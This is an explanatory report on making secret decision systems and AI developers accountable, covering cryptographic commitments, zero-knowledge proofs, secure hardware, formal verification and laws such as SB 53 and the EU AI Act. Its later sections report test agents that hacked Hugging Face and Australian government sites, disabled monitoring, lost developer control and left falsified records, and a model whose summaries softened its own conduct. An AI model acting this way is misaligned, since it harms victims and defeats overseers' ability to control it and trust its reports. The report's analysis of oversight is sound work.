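Under procedural regularity, the goal that Kroll and colleagues set, an institution applies one rule to everyone and fixes it before knowing whose cases will come up. Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision, and no interested party controls any random numbers used.

The institution starts with a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. A common way to make one is

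c = H(m, r)

To commit to a file m, such as the program containing its decision rule, the institution picks a long random number r and keeps it secret. It then publishes c, the code that a hash function H produces from m and r together. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code and gives an unrelated code if a single character changes. To open the commitment later, the institution reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute c.

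A commitment is hiding if c reveals nothing about m. The random number r stops an outsider who knows that m is either "grant" or "refuse" from running both words through H to see which one gives c. A commitment is binding if the institution cannot find a different file and random number that give the same c. The institution therefore cannot replace a discriminatory rule with a neutral one after somebody sues.

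An institution can still commit to gibberish, or claim to have lost r, the value needed to open the commitment. Kroll and his co-authors suggest that the overseer punish either act and presume that the missing file was unfavorable to the institution, as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

A zero-knowledge proof can give people assurance before any lawsuit. It shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For each decision, the institution publishes commitments to the rule, the person's data and the result, along with a proof that applying this rule to these data gives this result. If the commitment to the rule is the same in every case, people can tell that everybody faced the same rule.

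The institution can also prove some facts about the rule itself, for example that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if the application had listed the other gender. This would not rule out discrimination through a proxy, such as time spent in previous jobs, which is shorter on average for women who left work to have children.

### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues applied their scheme to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which offered 50,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries that had sent few recent immigrants. The State Department put the applicants from each of six regions in random order and took as many as it needed from the top of each list. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and programming errors that initially produced incorrect results in the 2012 lottery added to this suspicion. Winners also risked reprisals from people who thought the visas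 were rewards for secretly helping American agencies.

Publishing the program would not have removed the suspicion. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce a draw's result. An official could also rerun it in secret until a friend won. A friend with a 1% chance in each draw would win at least once in 300 runs with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

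The solution is to compute all the random numbers from one starting value, called a seed, so that the same seed always gives the same winners. The agency must not be able to choose the seed alone. Suppose the seed can be any digit from 0 to 9, and the agency picks 7 and publishes a commitment to it. An outsider then announces 5, and the agency opens its commitment. The seed is the sum modulo 10, or the last digit of 12, which is 2. The agency cannot change its 7 after hearing the 5 because the commitment is binding, and the outsider cannot aim for a particular seed because the commitment hides the 7. If at least one of them picks at random, every seed is equally likely.

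An agency that dislikes the result of 2 could still refuse to open its commitment. If it then gets a new draw, the chance of its preferred result rises from 1% to nearly 2%, and enough refusals would bring back the original problem. The rules should therefore specify in advance who takes over the draw and what penalty the agency faces if it refuses.

Kroll and his co-authors recommend mixing random numbers from several sources, since any one source may be faulty. An employee of an American lottery association went to prison for planting software that let him predict winning numbers. The 1969 military draft lottery was biased, though nobody is known to have rigged it.

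The whole lottery would run like this:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its program in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
2. When applications close, it publishes commitments to all of them.
3. The department and the outsiders produce the seed. If they did this earlier, an official could rearrange the list to put a friend in a winning place.
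4. The department announces the winners and proves that the committed program chose them from the committed applications.
5. If somebody challenges the result, a court can order the department to open the commitments and can check whether the program follows the statute.

The proof does not show that every application came from a real person. Kroll and his co-authors concede in a footnote that officials could invent applicants and give any places those applicants won to anyone they liked. An auditor would have to check whether a random sample of entries matched real people.

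### Sealed surveillance orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) applies these tools to surveillance orders that courts seal and then forget. Judge Stephen Smith, who had counted the forgotten orders in Houston, wanted each one to have a public cover sheet. The paper's cryptographic version of the cover sheet uses a public ledger, a record that people can add to but cannot edit.

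When a judge signs an order, the judge posts a commitment to it, along with the date the seal expires. The police use the order to demand data from a company, and post a commitment to the demand with a proof that it matches the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. On the expiry date, anybody can point to the entry and ask the court to open it.

A small example shows how the police can prove a match without naming the account. It uses a Pedersen commitment, which works differently from a hash. To make one, a person raises 2 to the power of the secret number, multiplies the result by 3 to the power of a random number, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder.

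- The order covers account 4. The judge picks the random number 6 and publishes 3, the remainder of 2⁴ × 3⁶.
- The police, who have the order and the judge's random number, pick 2 for their own and publish 6, the remainder of 2⁴ × 3².
- The police then reveal the difference between the two random numbers, which is 4. Anyone can check that 6 × 3⁴ = 486, which leaves 3 when divided by 23. That is the judge's figure, so the accounts match.

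Any account number from 0 to 10 could have produced the judge's 3 with a suitable random number, so an observer cannot tell which account it is. The police could cheat by trial and error with numbers this small, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Frankle and colleagues used a more general kind of proof, which lets the police show that their demand matches one of last month's orders without revealing which one. It needs a setup step that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could later forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, do this step jointly, which is safe if at least one of them is honest.

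Another goal was to produce national statistics without any court learning another court's figures. Each judge splits a number into random-looking shares and sends one to each regional appeal court. The table shows an example with three appeal courts, in which only the last two digits of each row's sum count.

| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 4 orders | 31 | 58 | 15 | 104 | 4 |
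| Judge with 9 orders | 72 | 20 | 17 | 109 | 9 |
| What the courts publish | 103 | 78 | 32 | 213 | 13 |

The total is correct, and no appeal court knows how many orders either judge issued unless all three pool their shares.

The design routes the calculation through twelve appeal courts. In a prototype test, with one computer simulating all the participants, adding up figures from 1,000 judges, slightly more than the roughly 900 federal judges, took under 20 seconds once the shares had arrived. A direct calculation among 300 judges, without the appeal courts as intermediaries, took nearly eight minutes. Harder questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders for Google data, took tens of minutes in the larger tests, which is still fast enough for statistics published once or twice a year.

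The system would make some real abuses harder. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under the system, a forged order would not have matched any judge's commitment. But a company and an agency could collude and post nothing. To catch this, Frankle and colleagues propose that the trial judge check the ledger when prosecutors use the data as evidence. That check would miss surveillance that never leads to a trial or that officials conceal through parallel construction.

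MIT News reported in 2018 that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges. Judge Smith hoped that court administrators would take up the idea.

Two members of the team, Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park, had earlier made a bolder proposal in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. An intelligence agency would use zero-knowledge proofs to show that it had obeyed secret rules. Such a proof would be better than an unsupported assurance, but the public still could not object to rules it had not read.

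### Proofs about machine learning models

A company can in principle prove several things about a model without revealing it. *VeriLoRA* (2025) distinguishes proofs that the model produced a given output, proofs about how the company trained it, and proofs of its overall accuracy or fairness. Cofone and Strandburg propose that institutions should disclose their error rates. With a proof of accuracy, a company could prove its model's error rate on an agreed set of cases while keeping the model secret.

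Proving facts about a secret system without revealing it is difficult because of the amount of computation required, as figures in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *DiFR* (2025) show.

| Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier (early system) | 15 million | One prediction | 88 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |
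| VGG-16 (newer system) | 15 million | One prediction | 2.2 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | One run of the model | 803 seconds | *DiFR* |
| Llama 2 (general-purpose system) | 7 billion | One token | 2,646 seconds | *DiFR* |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | One token | 150 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |

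The research teams used different hardware and methods, so the times are only roughly comparable. Checking a proof is much faster than generating it, and took 2.4 seconds for the 388-second proof.

*DiFR* calls such proofs impractical for production, citing an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would need about 18 days of proving, plus 23 days for commitments. That estimate looks too pessimistic. A company needs to commit to a model only once. The estimate also includes a complete run of the model for every token, but once the answer exists, a model like Llama can process the whole text in a single run. *Toward Web 4.0* puts the proof for a run over 2,048 tokens at under 15 minutes. Taking 15 minutes per answer is far too slow for a popular chatbot, but it might be acceptable for a decision about somebody's visa or benefits.

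An agency could also prove only a sample of its decisions. It would commit to each decision at the time, and an overseer would later pick 300 at random for it to prove. At 150 seconds each, the proofs would take about 12.5 hours. If the agency had used a different model in 1% of cases, the sample would very probably include at least one of them.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method that gives up some certainty. The operator commits to the intermediate values of a calculation, then opens the values along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. But the method reveals the opened values, and its security depends on the assumption that different models leave distinguishable values. The paper supports this assumption with experiments, but a court should ask how well it holds against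 an operator who is trying to cheat.

Proofs of training are harder because training updates a model many times. *VeriLoRA* covers fine-tuning, in which a company adjusts an existing model, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) also addresses the training of large language models. Such a proof could show that a model was trained on a committed set of data, which would be useful in a copyright dispute.

### Audits inside secure hardware

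Secure hardware offers a faster method. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program by its hash. A company could load its secret model into the protected area, an auditor could load secret test questions, and only the score would come out. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built such a prototype and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

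With hardware attestation, the model runs much faster than a zero-knowledge proof would allow, but the auditor has to trust the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems. An operator with an attestation key could sign statements about programs that never ran. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which the company under audit has if it owns the machine. The audit would be more convincing in a data centre that neither side controls.

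### Software that comes with a proof

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Unlike testing, it covers every input within the specification's scope. It used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In 2017 Kroll and colleagues expected the work required to fall sharply over the following decades.

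In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude turned existing tests into specifications and wrote the proofs. They ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody has to read them.

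Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal job for a language model, because the checker rejects nonsense and the model can try again. For the same reason, a court could accept a proof written by the accused company's own AI, provided the court trusts the checker and understands the statement that the proof establishes.

The work also exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") mentions one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of around 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

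The proofs show only that 239 test programs built from the libraries will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. These proofs are valuable for security, but a program that refused every application for benefits could also be proved never to crash.

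Even a specification that sounds complete may omit the main requirement. The blog kirancodes quotes one of the main theorems about a verified file compressor, that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, without compressing anything.

As Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, somebody has to write down what software should do before AI can prove that it does it. This is harder when the software applies a statute than when it compresses files, because legislators often leave a law vague when they cannot agree on anything more precise. Kroll and colleagues therefore intended their tools to supply evidence for a later human review, and did not expect programmers to settle what the law means.

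### What the forum still has to decide

Each tool can answer a factual question that courts otherwise have to take on trust, and each leaves a question for people to decide.

| Tool | Question it can answer | Question for a court or regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Did the institution change its rule or records afterwards? | Is the rule lawful? |
| Jointly produced seed | Did anyone steer the draw? | Should a lottery decide this at all? |
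| Zero-knowledge proof of a decision | Did the committed rule produce this result from the committed data? | Are the data true, and did the person have a chance to correct them? |
| Proof of an error rate | How often was the committed model wrong on these test cases? | Do the cases resemble the people affected, and is the rate acceptable? |
| Secure hardware | Did the audited program run on this machine? | Is the hardware trustworthy in this operator's hands? |
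| Formal verification | Does the program meet its specification? | Does the specification say what the law requires? |

Michigan's fraud program, MiDAS, could have passed the first and third of these tests. The state could have committed to its rule about unanswered questionnaires and attached a valid proof to every finding, and most of the findings would still have been wrong. A proof could have helped Eric Loomis a little more, by showing that COMPAS scored him by the same secret rule as everybody else. It could not have shown that the rule predicted reoffending in Wisconsin or that a judge should use it in sentencing.

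False data can be as harmful as a bad rule. If a court's records wrongly list a conviction, a proof will still confirm the score calculated from that error. The person affected can correct the mistake only if they can see the data, so an institution that offers proofs should still let people see their own records.

A proof about one decision also provides no evidence about decisions made without a proof. Kroll and colleagues note that American election officials have often replaced certified voting software with uncertified updates. An agency could likewise use a clean, committed model for the cases it expects to defend and another model elsewhere, much as the FBI's search log omitted the searches that agents made with a filter. Cryptography cannot force anyone to use the committed model, but a legislature could void any decision that lacks a valid proof and require the agency to send each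 person the proof with the decision. People would then have a reason to check the proof, although those who never learn that an agency made a decision about them would still depend on an inspector.

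## Overseeing AI developers and agencies that disclose in part

AI developers publish some documents with passages removed, send others to regulators in confidence, and occasionally let an outside reviewer read material withheld from the public. Few offer cryptographic proofs about their largest models. For years, developers decided for themselves what to disclose and to whom, but California, New York and the European Union now regulate some of these disclosures.

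### Redaction under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that one incident involving a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with every new model.

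*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) allows a company to redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53 requires AI developers to describe what they redact, much as American litigants must describe the privileged documents they withhold. A litigant's opponent can then ask a judge to read the documents, but SB 53 provides for no such review. It does not specify who may demand the unredacted version, so the Attorney General would presumably need a subpoena. The company has to keep that version for only five years.

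Other information goes only to the state. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Only staff with a specific need may read the summaries, which are exempt from the public records law. The state sees only the company's summary and has no express right to the underlying assessment.

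Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. From 2027 the office will give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking the act, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

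Outsiders can still use what the act makes public. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of ignoring its own framework. Under that framework, adopted in May, OpenAI must rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) ("OpenAI, accused of repeatedly breaking the AI law"), the group found no such ratings for three releases between June and September. OpenAI said it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under a separate, older framework, which the Midas Project says has no distinct test for loss of control.

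The Midas Project could do this without secret documents by comparing a published promise with published reports. But it cannot tell whether OpenAI kept the ratings private or never made them.

SB 53's definition of an incident turned out to be too narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The act did not cover this, and its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI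 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version follows California's law on several key definitions, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

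The shorter deadline may matter less than when it starts. In the governor's memo on the agreed changes, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. Under that wording, a developer could take two months to make that determination and still report on time.

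The final RAISE Act omits the outside audit requirement and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors.

### Europe's powers to look

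The EU's AI Act gives a regulator much stronger rights of access. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. If the documents don't show whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's normal interface or other technical means, including source code.

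Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding information or access.

In return, officials must protect trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the act. Signatories that develop the most capable models give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model without redactions. They publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, leaving out sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken the safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the act and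 show by other means that they do.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further in one respect, by giving people outside government access to companies' internal data. This access rule covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, not AI developers as such. A researcher who wants the data applies to a national regulator, which checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The study must concern serious risks to society, such as the effects of a recommendation algorithm on teenagers.

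The platform then has 15 days to object that disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way of providing the data, and the regulator decides. Researchers have been able to apply only since October 2025, so there are few results yet. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public.

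### Reviewers who read the whole report

Some outsiders read secret documents by agreement with the developer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has done this several times. In October 2025 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted version, agreed that the risk was very low, and published its disagreements with parts of the argument.

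METR ran a larger pilot in early 2026. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), four leading developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could redact claims before METR published anything.

A reviewer who has read the unredacted document can tell readers whether the missing passages would change its conclusion, which they can't learn from the redacted version alone. Readers have to trust the reviewer, as litigants trust a judge who reads a file in private. Unlike a judge, however, the reviewer is there at the developer's invitation, and the developer can decline to invite them again.

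### Six days at OpenAI

The most ambitious of these reviews followed the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026). They are unusually open about the terms of the review.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days on its premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including its reasoning, and a file of messages the agents had exchanged. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services free of charge.

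OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, although related events began in May and continued after 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. Everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the company's planned remedies were adequate. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it was published.

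OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. To protect themselves, the investigators put a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes a redaction. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. Other reviewers should adopt this practice, because a reviewer who cannot honestly sign such a statement can leave it out, and readers will notice that it is missing.

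The investigators could not check several things:

- They had no access to the model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said that it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the message activity. But many of the transcripts had gaps, so the set recorded only a little over 90% of it. This is a sensible test, and much better than accepting a compliance rate on trust, but both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI.
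- They found falsified entries in some of the records and could not rule out others that were harder to spot.
- They could not read everything themselves. They relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and its summaries sometimes described the conduct too charitably. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have.

LessWrong commenters responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but objected to the investigation's narrow scope and to OpenAI's control over the text. One wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The Board does not need an airline's permission to investigate or publish. METR itself has called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least to review the company's own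 investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The return visits count in OpenAI's favour. The investigators say that each one substantially improved their understanding, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have stopped after two days.

### What Australia was not told

OpenAI agents also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to California's later lawsuit. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that one was a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and that the government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

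OpenAI may not have known about the breach in June, in which case some of the three months passed before it discovered the breach. Either way, Australia could not change passwords or warn anyone until it was told. SB 53 would probably not have helped, because the breach apparently injured nobody and the act requires reports to authorities, not to the victim.

A developer may also disclose more incidents to a regulator than to the public. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. According to the following month's lawsuit, the company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, and one published case may cover several events. Still, the public had no way of knowing about the larger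 number.

### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. The state also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning it endangered a large part of the community. The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI operates, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

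If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, less than the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. A court could impose a much larger penalty by counting misleading statements separately, but the order and the profits probably matter more.

In its complaint, California alleges that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (quoted in Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was first reported.

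The complaint is public, so arguments about sealing will mostly concern the evidence. California's sealing rules, like those in federal courts, do not cover material that the parties only exchange before trial. Transcripts and internal risk assessments could therefore stay confidential under a protective order unless somebody files them to support an argument on the merits. If the case settled before then, the public would have only the complaint and OpenAI's own reports.

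### The double black box

Government agencies that use AI in secret are harder to oversee than private developers. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the problem a "double black box" in Just Security. The outer box is classification, which hides national security decisions from the public. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users and programmers may not understand.

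The public relies on substitutes to oversee what the government keeps secret, mainly Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. Deeks thinks they were already struggling before AI. Congressional committees have few staff and limited expertise, and courts largely defer to the executive. An inspector who obtains every classified document may still be unable to tell why an AI system recommended a target.

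Inspectors found the errors in the FBI's wiretap applications by comparing them with the supporting files. But if an analyst flags someone because a model gave them a high score, the file may contain the score and nothing to check it against. Inspectors could test the model on cases with known answers, but few of them have the skills to do so.

Deeks suggests that Congress pass a statute on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one for covert action, or at least require regular reports. Congress could also create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. She would also rely on less obvious checks, such as allied governments and the technology companies that supply the systems, since both know something about the secret tools and can refuse to cooperate. The committee seems more dependable, because allies and suppliers will act for their own reasons and do not answer to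 the American public.

The new AI laws largely do not cover the cases in which developers and agencies disclose only in part. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal something that no regulator knew to ask for. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal argues that American trade secret law already provides a suitable way to do this. Since 2016, people have been immune from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also disclose it in a court filing under seal.

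Katyal values this channel because the secret goes only to people with their own duties of confidentiality, and because the person disclosing it understands the system better than an outside researcher could. She cites figures on corporate fraud showing that employee tips first uncovered nearly 40% of cases, while internal audits first uncovered 16.5%. The threat of a report may also make companies more careful.

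She accepts that code may reveal little without the data, and that an employee may not know whether a biased result is illegal. The fraud figures may therefore not apply here, because an employee who sees a false invoice knows what it means. Most of her examples of faulty software came to light in other ways, such as a court order for the code of a breath-testing device, so they support disclosure in general more than reliance on insiders.

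The immunity also does not expressly cover claims for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and it applies only to suspected violations of law. SB 53 partly fills the second gap by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

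But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Outside reviewers such as METR's are not employees, although they may read more of the secret material than most staff.

### The arrangements compared

The table applies the five questions from the start of the report to each arrangement. The entries for classified AI describe the usual American position.

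| Arrangement | Who chooses what to withhold? | Who reads it independently? | What do others get instead? | What if the institution refuses? | When does the secrecy end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, on grounds set by law | Nobody routinely; the state gets some summaries | A description of each redaction and the reason for it | Up to $1 million per violation | No date; the duty to keep originals lapses after five years |
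| RAISE Act | Mainly the developer | A state office receives incident reports | A published safety framework | A civil fine | No automatic date |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, but not against the Commission | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Summaries, where needed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No automatic date |
| Digital Services Act | The platform can object; a regulator decides | Vetted researchers | The researchers' published results | Up to 6% of turnover | The raw data can stay private |
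| August 2026 investigation | OpenAI | Three invited investigators | A report with a statement about redactions | No legal penalty | No date |
| Whistleblowing under SB 53 | The employer, until an employee reports | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Yearly aggregated figures | A lawsuit, if the company retaliates | No date |
| Classified AI | The agency | Some legislators, inspectors and judges | Occasional reports | Often only political pressure | When the government declassifies the records |

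### The developers' case and the critics'

Developers' arguments about security and trade secrets are mainly arguments against publishing material, not against showing it to a regulator. The security argument is good, because a report that explains exactly which requests get past a model's safeguards would help people misuse the model. The trade secrets argument is also reasonable, because a rival could learn a great deal from how a company trained a model.

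Using developers' disclosures against them can discourage candour. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's publications, including its October report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. A developer that had investigated or published less would have given the state less evidence to use. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public but does not stop the Attorney General from relying on them in court. An AI law could protect frank internal assessments, as aviation and medicine protect voluntary reports. It should not protect the fact that an incident happened, because a company could then keep the incident out of court by reporting it.

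Critics mainly object that developers choose their own reviewers. A reviewer that depends on one company for access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if unpaid. Confidentiality agreements add to the problem. In 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5. In 2024, journalists revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped this condition.

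A developer can also turn reviewers away without penalty. SB 53 requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they may lawfully answer "not at all". Illinois's audit requirement removes that option. Developers there may still be able to choose their reviewers, since companies normally pick and pay their financial auditors too. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including ongoing oversight requirements.

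California could make a smaller change sooner by amending SB 53 to let a state official with technical staff read a random sample of the passages developers redact and publish how many met the legal grounds for redaction. The act already requires developers to keep those passages for five years. Developers would no longer be the only judges of their own redactions, and no secrets would have to be made public.
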